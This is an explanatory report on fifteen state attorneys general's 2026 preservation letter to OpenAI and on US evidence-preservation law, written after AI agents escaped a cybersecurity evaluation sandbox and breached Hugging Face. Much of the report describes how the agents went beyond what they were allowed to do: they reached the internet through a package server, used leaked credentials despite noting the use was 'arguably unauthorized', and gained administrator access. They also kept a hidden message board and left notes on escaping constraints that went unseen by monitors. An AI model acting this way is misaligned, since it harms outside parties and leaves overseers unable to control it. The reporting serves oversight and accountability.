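# The Fifteen Attorneys General's Letter to OpenAI on the Hugging Face Breach

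## The breach and the fifteen officials who wrote to OpenAI

On 3 August 2026, fifteen Republican state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, sent a letter to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The letter concerned a breach in July, when AI systems that OpenAI was testing escaped the computers meant to contain them and spent most of three days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person directed the attack. The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to keep its records of the breach, not punish employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of test that had gone wrong.

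Lawyers call such a document a preservation letter, a written notice to a possible defendant to keep evidence because litigation may follow. It was not a lawsuit, and no judge had approved it. Few state investigators had dealt with much of the kind of evidence it covered, so a few terms need defining first.

### Agents, evaluations, sandboxes and transcripts

An agent is an AI model set up to take actions on a computer over many steps, not only to answer questions. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This can go on for days. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) defines agents similarly and adds that they work "with little or no human oversight". One model can power many agents at once, each working on its own task. The attorneys general, relying on early press reports, wrote of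 a single agent, but OpenAI later described a large and shifting group of them.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The one at issue, ExploitGym, is a cybersecurity evaluation in which the agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, known as a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those tasks may have no known solution. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs before release. The company switched off the filters that normally stop a model from hacking, because the test would otherwise have partly measured the filters.

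The sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from the internet and other systems, was supposed to make this safe. OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The ones for ExploitGym had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software packages through a server inside OpenAI's network, and that server could reach the internet.

A transcript is the stored record of one agent's run, including its actions and, where kept, its written reasoning. Current models typically write out intermediate steps (their "chain of thought") before they act. When OpenAI investigated the breach, its staff reviewed the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs. They found that one agent, discussing the use of a leaked Hugging Face credential, had written "This is arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. It is hard to say whether a sentence like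 that reflects knowledge, but it is much easier to use as evidence of what OpenAI could have caught by reading transcripts as they came in.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made roughly that point in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Delangue called the analysis of "agent logs and traces" the "101 of agent monitoring". After the hack, Delangue had personally asked OpenAI to release redacted traces, which are much the same as transcripts. Ordinary system logs are separate records that show what servers did, but not the reasoning behind a command. Reuters reported that OpenAI's staff found their first clues in internal logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

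### The breach, day by day

The fullest account of the breach is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The attorneys general did not have it when they wrote to the company a little over three weeks earlier. The outline below follows the report except where another source is named.

Two models powered the agents. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part and ran with reduced safeguards.

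On 8 July agents reached the public internet from inside the sandbox. The same day they set up an unauthorized message board on a shared internal server, where they left each other notes. This was the second such board; the first dated from May, and some OpenAI staff had seen signs of it. Agents stuck on their tasks began to look elsewhere for the answers and reasoned that Hugging Face might host them. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

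From 11 to 13 July the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. They ran commands on dozens of servers, took more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had already given Reuters the same dates in July, so the two companies agree on the dates.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out from end to end. The company did not yet know whose system it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

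Two days later, an internal alert warned OpenAI staff of unusual activity on the company's research network, and they began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up. That match and other traces Hugging Face had seen linked the two investigations. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

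In that first post, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and named ExploitGym as the test, but gave no dates for the escape or the intrusion. On 24 July, Reuters cited unnamed sources who put the first escape attempt at around 9 July, a day after the date OpenAI later gave for the agent's internet access. They said the company took at least a week to realise that its own agent was responsible. One source said Hugging Face had called the FBI by then. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

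Others also wanted more information. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thought OpenAI should share "far more details" so that people could learn from the case. On 28 July, OpenAI added to its post that the unreleased model was a research prototype, and that during the Hugging Face incident the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. A day later it named the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, as its outside reviewers. The attorneys general took their figure of more than 17,000 "attacker actions" from an interim technical timeline that Hugging Face had published.

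### What a state attorney general can do

A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, elected in most states. The post is separate from that of the US Attorney General, who runs the federal Department of Justice. A state attorney general acts as the state government's lawyer and can investigate and sue companies under state law. The role matters to OpenAI because attorneys general enforce laws that protect the public, above all their state's consumer-protection statute, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

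Statutes of this kind typically let an attorney general investigate before suing anyone. The usual tool is a subpoena, a legally binding order to hand over documents or information by a set date. If the investigation finds evidence of a violation, the office can ask a court for an order to stop the practice and for money, often a penalty for each violation. The details differ from state to state. An attorney general doesn't need any of these powers to send a letter, and can write to any company about any subject.

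Each attorney general enforces their own state's law and can also sue under certain federal statutes, including those on children's online privacy and health privacy. Iowa's attorney general, for example, cannot sue under the Utah statute. Fifteen attorneys general who sign a letter as a "coalition" do not create a legal body with powers of its own. The company in effect receives fifteen separate warnings, and a reply that satisfies Iowa's attorney general does not bind the attorney general of Texas.

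Attorneys general write together mostly because it takes each office little work and adds weight. One office prepares the text and the rest sign, so a state with few technology lawyers can take part in a matter it might never have opened alone. The company then faces fifteen possible investigations. A joint letter also has political uses. Someone shared this one with Fox News Digital, and Iowa and Pennsylvania both issued press releases about it. Signing doesn't commit a state to further action or prevent it from acting alone. On 21 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena from one of the fifteen, acting alone.

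### The signatories

The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent on its own letterhead, carries these names:

| State | Attorney general |
|---|---|
| Iowa | Brenna Bird |
| Alabama | Steve Marshall |
| Arkansas | Tim Griffin |
| Florida | James Uthmeier |
| Idaho | Raúl R. Labrador |
| Indiana | Todd Rokita |
| Kansas | Kris Kobach |
| Missouri | Catherine Hanaway |
| Montana | Austin Knudsen |
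| Nebraska | Mike Hilgers |
| Oklahoma | Gentner Drummond |
| Pennsylvania | Dave Sunday |
| South Carolina | Alan Wilson |
| Texas | Ken Paxton |
| Utah | Derek E. Brown |

*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, mistakenly lists Alaska instead of Arkansas. Griffin signed the letter for Arkansas, and no Alaskan official signed it, so the signature pages are a better source for anyone at OpenAI listing the offices to answer. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, did not sign, nor did New York, which was already running its own investigation.

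### Earlier dealings between the states and OpenAI

By August several of these offices had been after OpenAI for months, on other grounds.

The May letter is the least well documented. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that Republican attorneys general wrote to Altman that month "demanding answers on OpenAI's nonprofit status". OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, was then in court accusing Altman of abandoning that mission. Fox gives neither a date nor signatories for the letter, and may have conflated two better-documented ones. On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026), a congressional committee with no attorneys general on it, wrote to Altman about the private investments of OpenAI's leaders, citing evidence from the nonprofit litigation. On 12 May Montana's Knudsen and nine other attorneys general wrote to the chair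 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports that they asked the regulator to scrutinise OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public. They worried that state pension funds would become "forced buyers" of stock in a company whose chief executive had reported conflicts of interest.

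On 1 June, Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) presented the suit as the first of its kind by any state. The complaint accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida wants damages and an end to the practices. Its prosecutors had also opened a criminal investigation after reading the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Responding to reports about that shooting and a second one, OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly urged the users to seek help and that it had cooperated with the police.

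On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a much larger group. It covered advertising, how OpenAI keeps people on ChatGPT, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. The group's size comes from press reports. Stan (2026) put it at 42 attorneys general in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, while the Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) mentioned only "several states". The AP had emailed a dozen attorneys general for details but had received no reply when the story ran. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* cites a report that Colorado was helping to lead the investigation. OpenAI would not confirm who else had joined, Mealha (2026) noted in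 *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push*. Still, if all 42 come from the fifty states, at least seven of the August signatories must also be in the New York group. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

All of this concerned people who use ChatGPT or might buy OpenAI's shares. The August letter, by contrast, was about an internal test, run largely on a model that no customer had used, and OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data. That makes consumer-protection law a less obvious fit than it was in Florida's suit.

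### Bird's reasons for writing

In the press release that accompanied the letter, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bird said AI can be "a powerful tool for good, when harnessed safely", but OpenAI had managed a security test so badly that its tool got into other networks and then attacked another company for days. "The AI weaponized itself, which is extremely scary," Bird said. Bird also said OpenAI had "downplayed the severity of this breach" and been vague in public, which had bred distrust. The stated aims were to find out what really happened and to make sure it never happens again.

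The charge of vagueness has some merit. On 3 August the public still knew mainly from Reuters and Hugging Face how long the intrusion had lasted and how slow OpenAI had been to notice it. The charge that OpenAI "downplayed" the incident is harder to support, because the company's first post called it unprecedented. But that post also presented the episode as a joint effort with Hugging Face, including in the headline, and a reader could think from it that OpenAI's own security team had been quick.

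Attorney General Sunday of Pennsylvania argued more broadly that when companies release powerful systems without enough safeguards, the consequences reach well beyond the developer. OpenAI had not released the research model, which got out during a test. But Sunday also asked that companies be "transparent and accountable when something goes wrong". OpenAI addressed that request through a spokesperson, who told Fox Business that the company took the attorneys general's questions seriously and would send them its technical report once the review was complete.

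## What the letter asks for, item by item

In the letter, the attorneys general describe what they believe happened and make three requests, about records, staff and testing. They ask no questions, although OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took their questions seriously. They also don't request documents or a reply, so OpenAI could have done everything in the letter without writing back.

### Where the officials "ask" and where they "demand"

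In the text on the Iowa Attorney General's Office's letterhead, the officials "ask" OpenAI to preserve records and "ask" it to halt the tests, but "demand" that it protect its staff. It is unclear how much the difference in verbs matters. The staff request begins "We further demand", which suggests the drafters saw the earlier requests as demands too. The halt request combines "ask" with "cease and desist", which lawyers normally use to demand that someone stop. The only specific penalty is for failing to preserve records, although that request uses the softer "ask". If litigation follows, OpenAI could face "spoliation sanctions", meaning court penalties for losing evidence.

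The letter demands that OpenAI not act against anyone for "protected whistleblowing activity" or for reporting "unlawful or harmful activities by OpenAI". Only the first category depends on what the law protects, so the second would cover an employee who reports something dangerous but legal. The officials don't specify whether the report has to go to a regulator, a manager or a journalist.

The attorneys general ask OpenAI to halt internal evaluations that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", a phrase from OpenAI's first post about the breach. In the next sentence, they warn that such tests pose an imminent risk "unless and until" OpenAI shows it can run them responsibly. They don't explicitly say that OpenAI may resume the tests once it has shown this, though most readers will take the warning that way. They also don't say who would decide whether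 OpenAI had shown it, or what standard of proof would apply.

In its press release, the Iowa Attorney General's Office combined the two sentences, so that the halt itself lasts "unless and until" OpenAI makes its case. It also changed the description of what must stop to "all tests that led to this hacking". Under that wording, OpenAI could argue that it had complied before the letter arrived, because it had blocked ExploitGym by 20 July. The letter's own wording would also require OpenAI to stop similar tests under other names.

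### How the coverage blurred the requests

Several news reports turned a request to keep records into a request to hand them over. Knowles (2026), in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, correctly mentioned preservation first but then described a letter "requesting documents, internal communications, model logs and other materials". Fox Business reported that the coalition wanted certain materials preserved and had "further requested records" about safety policies and employee concerns, although the letter lists all of these together as materials to keep. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* correctly described the letter as a preservation notice in one paragraph but wrote in another that it "demands every step OpenAI took in response". MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) mentioned only preservation but described the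 officials as "directing" the company, which they had no power to do by letter.

The attorneys general's own offices were no more careful in describing the letter. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote that the coalition "demands" preservation. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) also called the halt request "a demand" when announcing a subpoena later in August. All three offices used the phrase "transparency and accountability", which comes from Iowa's press release. Neither word appears in the letter.

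OpenAI could have complied fully with this letter without sending the fifteen states anything, whereas sending nothing would have defied a document request. Its promise to send its technical report went beyond what the officials had asked for, and keeping that promise would not show that it had kept its records.

A week later, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter in which 29 members of the US House of Representatives put 23 numbered questions to Altman, many with several parts, called on OpenAI to release its logs publicly, and gave it until 24 August. The members had no more power than the attorneys general to compel an answer by letter, but because they set a deadline, anyone could check on 25 August whether OpenAI had met it.

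### Categories 1 to 4: the July breach

All eleven categories open with the words "All materials relating in any way to". The first covers the intrusion into Hugging Face, including the other accounts and services the agents used. According to OpenAI's update of 28 July, the agents used code-paste websites, screenshot services and other public web tools in addition to the four accounts.

Category 2 covers how OpenAI discovered or became aware of the intrusion. That includes the alert of 19 July and the inquiry OpenAI made as a Hugging Face customer two days earlier.

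Category 3 is about the "pre-release model", a label the officials took from OpenAI's first post. OpenAI had since called the model a research prototype, but it is clear which model the officials meant. The category's scope is less clear. Everything relating to a model would include its training data, the code that trained it and its researchers' emails, most of which probably have nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI also had models derived from this one, which the officials don't mention. GPT-5.6 Sol has no category of its own, so OpenAI has to keep records about it only if they relate to the breach or another listed topic.

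Category 4 covers internal reviews and investigations of the breach, and public statements about it. It includes drafts of the blog posts and, because OpenAI was still investigating, records that did not yet exist on 3 August. Category 1 covers OpenAI's correspondence with METR and Redwood Research because it relates to the intrusion, even if these outside reviewers' assessment does not count as "internal" under category 4.

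### Categories 5 to 8: similar cases, attack tests and agents' notes

These four categories go beyond the July breach, largely because of changes the officials made in square brackets when quoting OpenAI. OpenAI had disclosed cases in which "the models" used publicly exposed credentials on other services, which might mean only the models under review. In category 5, the officials quote that passage but change "the models" to "[any] models". They kept the word "other", however, which in OpenAI's post meant services other than Hugging Face. OpenAI later disclosed in its technical report that agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May. Read literally, category 5 doesn't cover those two cases, although category 7 probably does.

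Category 6 covers current and past evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks, and gives any use of ExploitGym as the example. The officials dropped "internal" from OpenAI's original phrase, "an internal evaluation", but kept the word in their request to stop testing. They therefore asked OpenAI to keep whatever it holds on attack tests that outsiders ran, but did not ask for those tests to stop, though they may not have intended this difference. Outsiders had run such tests. The House members cited two unsanctioned actions by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, and a separate case at Irregular, a firm that evaluates OpenAI's models.

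Category 7 covers records of any "prior incident" in which an OpenAI model or agent intruded into or accessed a computer without authorization. This includes break-ins on OpenAI's own servers, since the wording isn't limited to other companies' computers. On 19 July, after the Hugging Face breach and before the letter, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI treats its agents' attacks on its own infrastructure as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Category 7 covers the 19 July episode only if "prior" means before the letter rather than before the breach. OpenAI would have to keep the records either way, because the alert that day, which staff traced to ExploitGym (category 6), led to the discovery of the breach (category 2).

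The wording of category 8 comes from Reuters, whose sources described an agent that "left notes apparently for future versions of itself" with instructions for escaping OpenAI's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were related to the breach. The attorneys general want OpenAI to keep the notes and records of what it did about them.

The phrase "future versions of itself" in category 8 is a problem because agents also left messages for each other. According to OpenAI's account of 26 August, an agent usually left a note as a memory aid, and other agents then found it and realised they could use the same place to talk. The first post on the message board, on 12 May, asked whether anyone had a missing file. A narrow reader of category 8 could leave that post out because it was addressed to other agents. That would be a mistake, since agents later used the board to share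 ways of reaching the internet. The House members worded their request better, asking about "instructions, notes, code, or other artifacts" left for later model instances to find.

The attorneys general allege, citing Reuters, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, but none of the letter's eleven categories mentions monitoring failures. The closest is category 9, on oversight of evaluations.

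### Categories 9 to 11: procedures, concerns and people

Category 9 covers every policy, procedure, practice, protocol or form of oversight meant to keep "any evaluation of OpenAI models" safe. This includes safety procedures for evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, such as a test of whether a model gives sound medical advice.

Category 10 covers concerns, complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards in testing, including more human monitoring of OpenAI's "developmental programs", a term the officials don't define. They also don't specify whose concerns they mean, so an outside researcher's email to OpenAI and an engineer's complaint to a manager would both count.

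Category 11, on staff "involved in, or with knowledge of" the other ten topics, is the broadest. Its practical use is to make OpenAI identify who ran the tests, who saw the warnings and who decided what to do, so that it can secure those people's messages before anyone deletes them. Practically everyone at the company knew of the breach after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, so the category, read literally, covers every record about practically every employee, including payroll records, though it is hard to believe that anyone intended this.

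### "Relating in any way", with no dates

A record can relate to the breach "in any way" without being important or even accurate. A calendar entry for a meeting about ExploitGym qualifies, as does a joke about it in a chat channel. Wording this broad is easier to defend in a preservation letter than in a subpoena, because a preservation letter doesn't yet require anyone to search, read or hand over anything. Keeping all these records is still a burden. Reuters' sources described evaluations that produced more data than staff could keep up with, and category 6 covers all the data from every ExploitGym run, including runs in which nothing went wrong.

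The officials also gave no start date. Categories 1 to 4 are naturally tied to July, but the other seven could technically cover everything back to the first model OpenAI ever tested. The officials had a decent reason to leave the date open, since they didn't know when the trouble had begun. Fortune (2026) later dated the activities leading up to the breach to May, and the timeline in OpenAI's technical report starts even earlier, on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the package server. A start date of 1 July would have excluded most of the warning signs. Alabama could have been more precise, but according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, at least one of the sixteen requests in the state's subpoena has no date limit either.

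The letter gives no end date, so OpenAI cannot tell from it when it may resume deleting material. The list of eleven categories is not exhaustive, since the officials ask for "all potentially relevant" material and introduce the categories with "among other things". Apart from public statements about the breach itself, the list does not cover advertising, customer contracts or promises about the safety of OpenAI's products. Yet the officials raise possible violations of consumer-protection law, where what a company told its customers can matter a great deal. A careful lawyer would add those records to the legal hold, the internal order that suspends deletion.

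### A worked example: the alert of 27 June

OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that it had received an earlier warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for open network connections, inside its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, in which the agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised" that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they made the decision themselves. If they only advised, someone else may have made the decision, and the messages from that day should show who.

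The officials knew nothing about this alert when they wrote, so it is a fair test of their wording.

| Record | Plainly covered by | Arguably covered by |
|---|---|---|
| Alert log | 6 | 1, 7 |
| Staff messages about stopping the run | 6, 9 | 1, 7, 10 |
| Transcripts of the agents in the run | 6, and 3 where the internal-only research model powered the agent | 1, 7, 8 |

Category 6 most clearly covers the port sweep because it applies to any use of ExploitGym. Nobody has to prove that the sweep was an "incident" or that it led to the July breach. Category 1 requires a link to that breach. It would be hard to argue that the June events don't relate to it "in any way", because OpenAI itself put them in a chapter headed "Relevant Activity Prior to Incident", even though the agents used a different weakness in July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server. There is also a good case that Category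 7 applies, because agents had taken administrator credentials on the package server the day before the alert.

Relying on category 10 alone would be risky. It covers a staff message urging colleagues to stop the run, because that recommends an additional safeguard, but probably not one saying "leave it running." OpenAI would then be able to keep the objections and delete the record of the decision to continue. Category 6 covers both kinds of message, and category 9 adds the rules under which on-call staff made such decisions.

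OpenAI would have to keep the transcripts from the whole run. That includes agents that worked on their own tasks and never used the message board, because they were still part of a use of ExploitGym. Their transcripts might even help OpenAI by showing how many agents behaved well.

The list covers similar behaviour in training much less clearly. On 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. This was a training run, so categories 6 and 9 don't apply. Category 7 is a weaker fit because the agent never got the access it wanted, and the file wasn't a note to anyone. That leaves mainly the phrase "relating in any way" in category 1. The phrase is probably broad enough to cover the episode, since OpenAI begins its own account of the run-up to the breach there, but a lawyer applying the list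 in early August could easily have missed it.

### What OpenAI's lawyer would have to clarify

The word "incident" needs a definition first. In its report, OpenAI mentions opening a security incident on 5 July, after the package server had failed, but does not mention opening one for the 27 June alert. If the company searched only its formal incident files, it might not find that alert. Other cases could be filed under a different label. After Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked a German wiki, the company classed the episode as misalignment, the field's term for an AI system not doing what its developers intend, Fortune (2026) reported in September. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. The House members avoided the problem by listing the conduct they meant, such as obtaining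 credentials the agent was never issued or evading monitoring.

"Unauthorized" access is almost as hard to define. OpenAI had given its agents a shared password for the package server, and in May they used it to build their message board without breaking into anything. They had permission to use the server, but not for that purpose. Whether this counts as unauthorized access is debatable, so it is safer to keep the records until the question is settled.

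The officials also do not define "OpenAI". The Alabama Attorney General (2026) named six entities in the subpoena, including the OpenAI Foundation, along with their employees, board members and affiliates. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees OpenAI's safety practices, and a legal hold that covered only the operating company could miss the committee's papers.

The officials ask OpenAI to preserve "documents, data, and information", which they then call "materials". Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves, are data in any ordinary sense, and category 3 covers everything relating to the research model. It would therefore be reckless for OpenAI to delete the weights on the theory that they aren't materials. By the time of the letter, OpenAI had encrypted the model and restricted access to it. The officials don't say whether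 one secure copy is enough, though it may well be. They also don't say whether OpenAI must keep the model in runnable condition, which would mean saving the surrounding software, instructions and tool settings too. An investigator might want to rerun it on ExploitGym to see how the agents came to attack Hugging Face, but the officials asked OpenAI to stop exactly that kind of test.

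## When a company must preserve evidence

OpenAI would have had to keep much of this material even if the fifteen officials had never written. US courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, whether or not anyone has filed or threatened one. This duty comes from common law, the rules judges have made through their decisions, so it applies even though the Iowa Attorney General's Office cited no statute or court order as the basis for the preservation request.

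The letter therefore gives notice of a duty that exists without it. Ignoring it is not contempt of court and carries no automatic fine. OpenAI would be penalized for losing records only if litigation followed and a judge found that it should have kept them. The letter mainly gave the officials proof of what the company knew as of 3 August. After that date, OpenAI could hardly argue that it had not expected the states to sue, since they had written that they would "take decisive action". It also could not say that nobody had told it the agents' notes mattered. But the officials could not create a duty to keep records just by listing them. Category 11, read literally, covers payroll records, and the officials' request does not make those relevant evidence.

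The New York Times has already used a letter against OpenAI in this way. It sued the company in December 2023 for copying its articles, and on 23 January 2024 it sent OpenAI a letter reminding it to preserve ChatGPT's output, among other things. In July 2026 the Times and several other publishers, the News Plaintiffs (2026), cited that letter in a motion for sanctions. OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence had existed since the lawsuit at the latest, so the letter only showed that the company had no excuse for overlooking it.

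### Rule 37(e), step by step

Spoliation is the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In federal court, the penalties for spoliation of electronic records depend on Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form on 1 December 2015. Before then, the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligence could be enough for a judge to let jurors assume that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it. Several, including those covering California and New York, thought it could, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. Under the new rule, negligence is no longer enough for electronic data. The older law still applies to physical evidence, such as an engineer's paper notebook.

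A judge first asks whether the company had a duty to preserve the data. Grimm (2015), then a federal judge, explained that the rule doesn't create this duty but leaves the existing common-law duty in place. If the company deleted the data before it could foresee litigation, the inquiry ends, however useful the data would have been.

The judge then looks at whether the company took reasonable steps to preserve the evidence. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the committee behind the rule did not require those steps to be perfect. A company that switched off deletion and then lost a server in a flood should avoid any penalty. Judges also consider how sophisticated the company is. This won't help OpenAI, whose lawyers have been arguing about deleted data since January 2025.

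A company faces no consequence for losing data, even carelessly, if it can restore or replace the data. For instance, the recipient may have kept a message that an employee deleted, or there may be a backup. A lost transcript is harder to replace, because a model given the same task twice will rarely write the same thing.

If the data are gone for good, the available sanction depends on harm and intent:

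- Where the loss damages the other side's case, which lawyers call prejudice, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the damage and no more. That might mean letting the other side tell the jury about the loss, or barring the company from using related evidence. The judge doesn't have to find bad intent.
- Where the company meant to deprive the other side of the data, the judge can presume that the data were unfavourable, or tell jurors that they may or must presume it. The judge can also dismiss the company's claims or enter a default judgment, which means the company loses without a trial. Gross negligence isn't enough for any of this.

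On 27 June, staff exchanged messages about whether to stop the ExploitGym run. If a chat tool had automatically deleted those messages in late July, and OpenAI already had a duty to preserve them by then, a judge would want to know why nobody had switched the deletion off. The alert log might show that the run continued, but probably not what staff thought it was doing. The loss would therefore prejudice a state trying to show that OpenAI had known of the danger. The state could probably tell the jury about the missing messages. To also get the presumption that they were unfavorable to OpenAI, it would need evidence that someone at the company had deliberately let the deletion go ahead.

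### State courts may be stricter or more lenient

Rule 37(e) governs federal courts, but a state suing under its own consumer-protection statute will often sue in its own courts, where judges can apply state spoliation law. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, another *Judicature* article, points out that the rule prevents federal judges from relying on that law.

In *Story v. RAJ Properties* (2005), Alabama's Supreme Court weighed how important the evidence was, how culpable the party that lost it was, what fairness required, whether the information was available elsewhere, and whether a lighter sanction would work. Intent is only part of one of these factors, so an Alabama judge has more room than a federal judge to punish careless loss severely. Iowa is closer to the federal approach. Its Supreme Court held in *Phillips v. Covenant Clinic* (2001) that jurors may draw an inference against a party that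 destroyed evidence intentionally, but not against one that destroyed it negligently or through a routine procedure.

Private plaintiffs may well sue OpenAI in California, its home state. California's discovery statute still protects companies from sanctions for data lost through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. The federal rule had a similar protection from 2006 to 2015, according to committee commentary reprinted by the legal blog e-Discovery Team. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that the state's protection ends once litigation is reasonably foreseeable, which it took to mean probable, not merely possible.

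OpenAI can't know in advance which court would rule on a loss of evidence, so its lawyers would be wise to plan for the approach of Alabama, the state that has gone furthest.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

In the publishers' case, a judge did issue an order. The publishers argue that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and the output logs, which store its answers to users, could help prove it. OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations, often because users had asked it to. In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the exchange of evidence, to make the company keep all of them. Wang refused at first, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing users' wishes and privacy laws.

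By May, OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would keep the data without an order. Wang (2025), in an *Order* of 13 May, cited this as one reason for directing the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even to data that privacy law might require OpenAI to delete.

OpenAI asked for reconsideration two days later. It argued that it had kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little, and that saving them was out of proportion to the needs of the case. Wang (2025) rejected the request on 16 May in a second *Order*, returning to a hypothetical from the January hearing in which a user who has used ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many users did this, the deleted conversations would contain more copying than the ones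 OpenAI had kept, and a sample of the kept ones would be misleading. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, calling this a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang told the company in May that the order was "not forever". It lasted four and a half months. Both sides agreed to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended the duty to save new data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue saving the logs of accounts linked to websites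 that the publishers had named. The agreement did not change either side's duties under Rule 37(e), so the publishers could still seek penalties for earlier deletions.

The News Plaintiffs moved for sanctions in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and kept deleting after Wang's order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in an agreed sample of 20 million because the originals were gone. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the New York Daily News, accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The two sides were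 still disputing the motion in mid-August.

The publishers object that OpenAI made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them. A judge may well decide that these logs are not "lost" in the sense of Rule 37(e), because the compressed files still exist and OpenAI's own witness estimated what it would cost to retrieve 20 million of them. The deleted conversations are a more serious problem for OpenAI, especially any that it deleted while the order was in force. For those, the publishers can also rely on Rule 37(b), which lets a judge punish disobedience of a court order without making the findings that Rule 37(e) requires. The attorneys general can't use Rule 37(b), because no judge ordered OpenAI to do what they asked.

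OpenAI's refusal to say what it was keeping helped bring about the 2025 order. The fifteen officials hadn't asked for a reply, but a one-page letter listing what the company had stopped deleting, and when, would have given them less reason to go to a judge.

### Google's deleted chats

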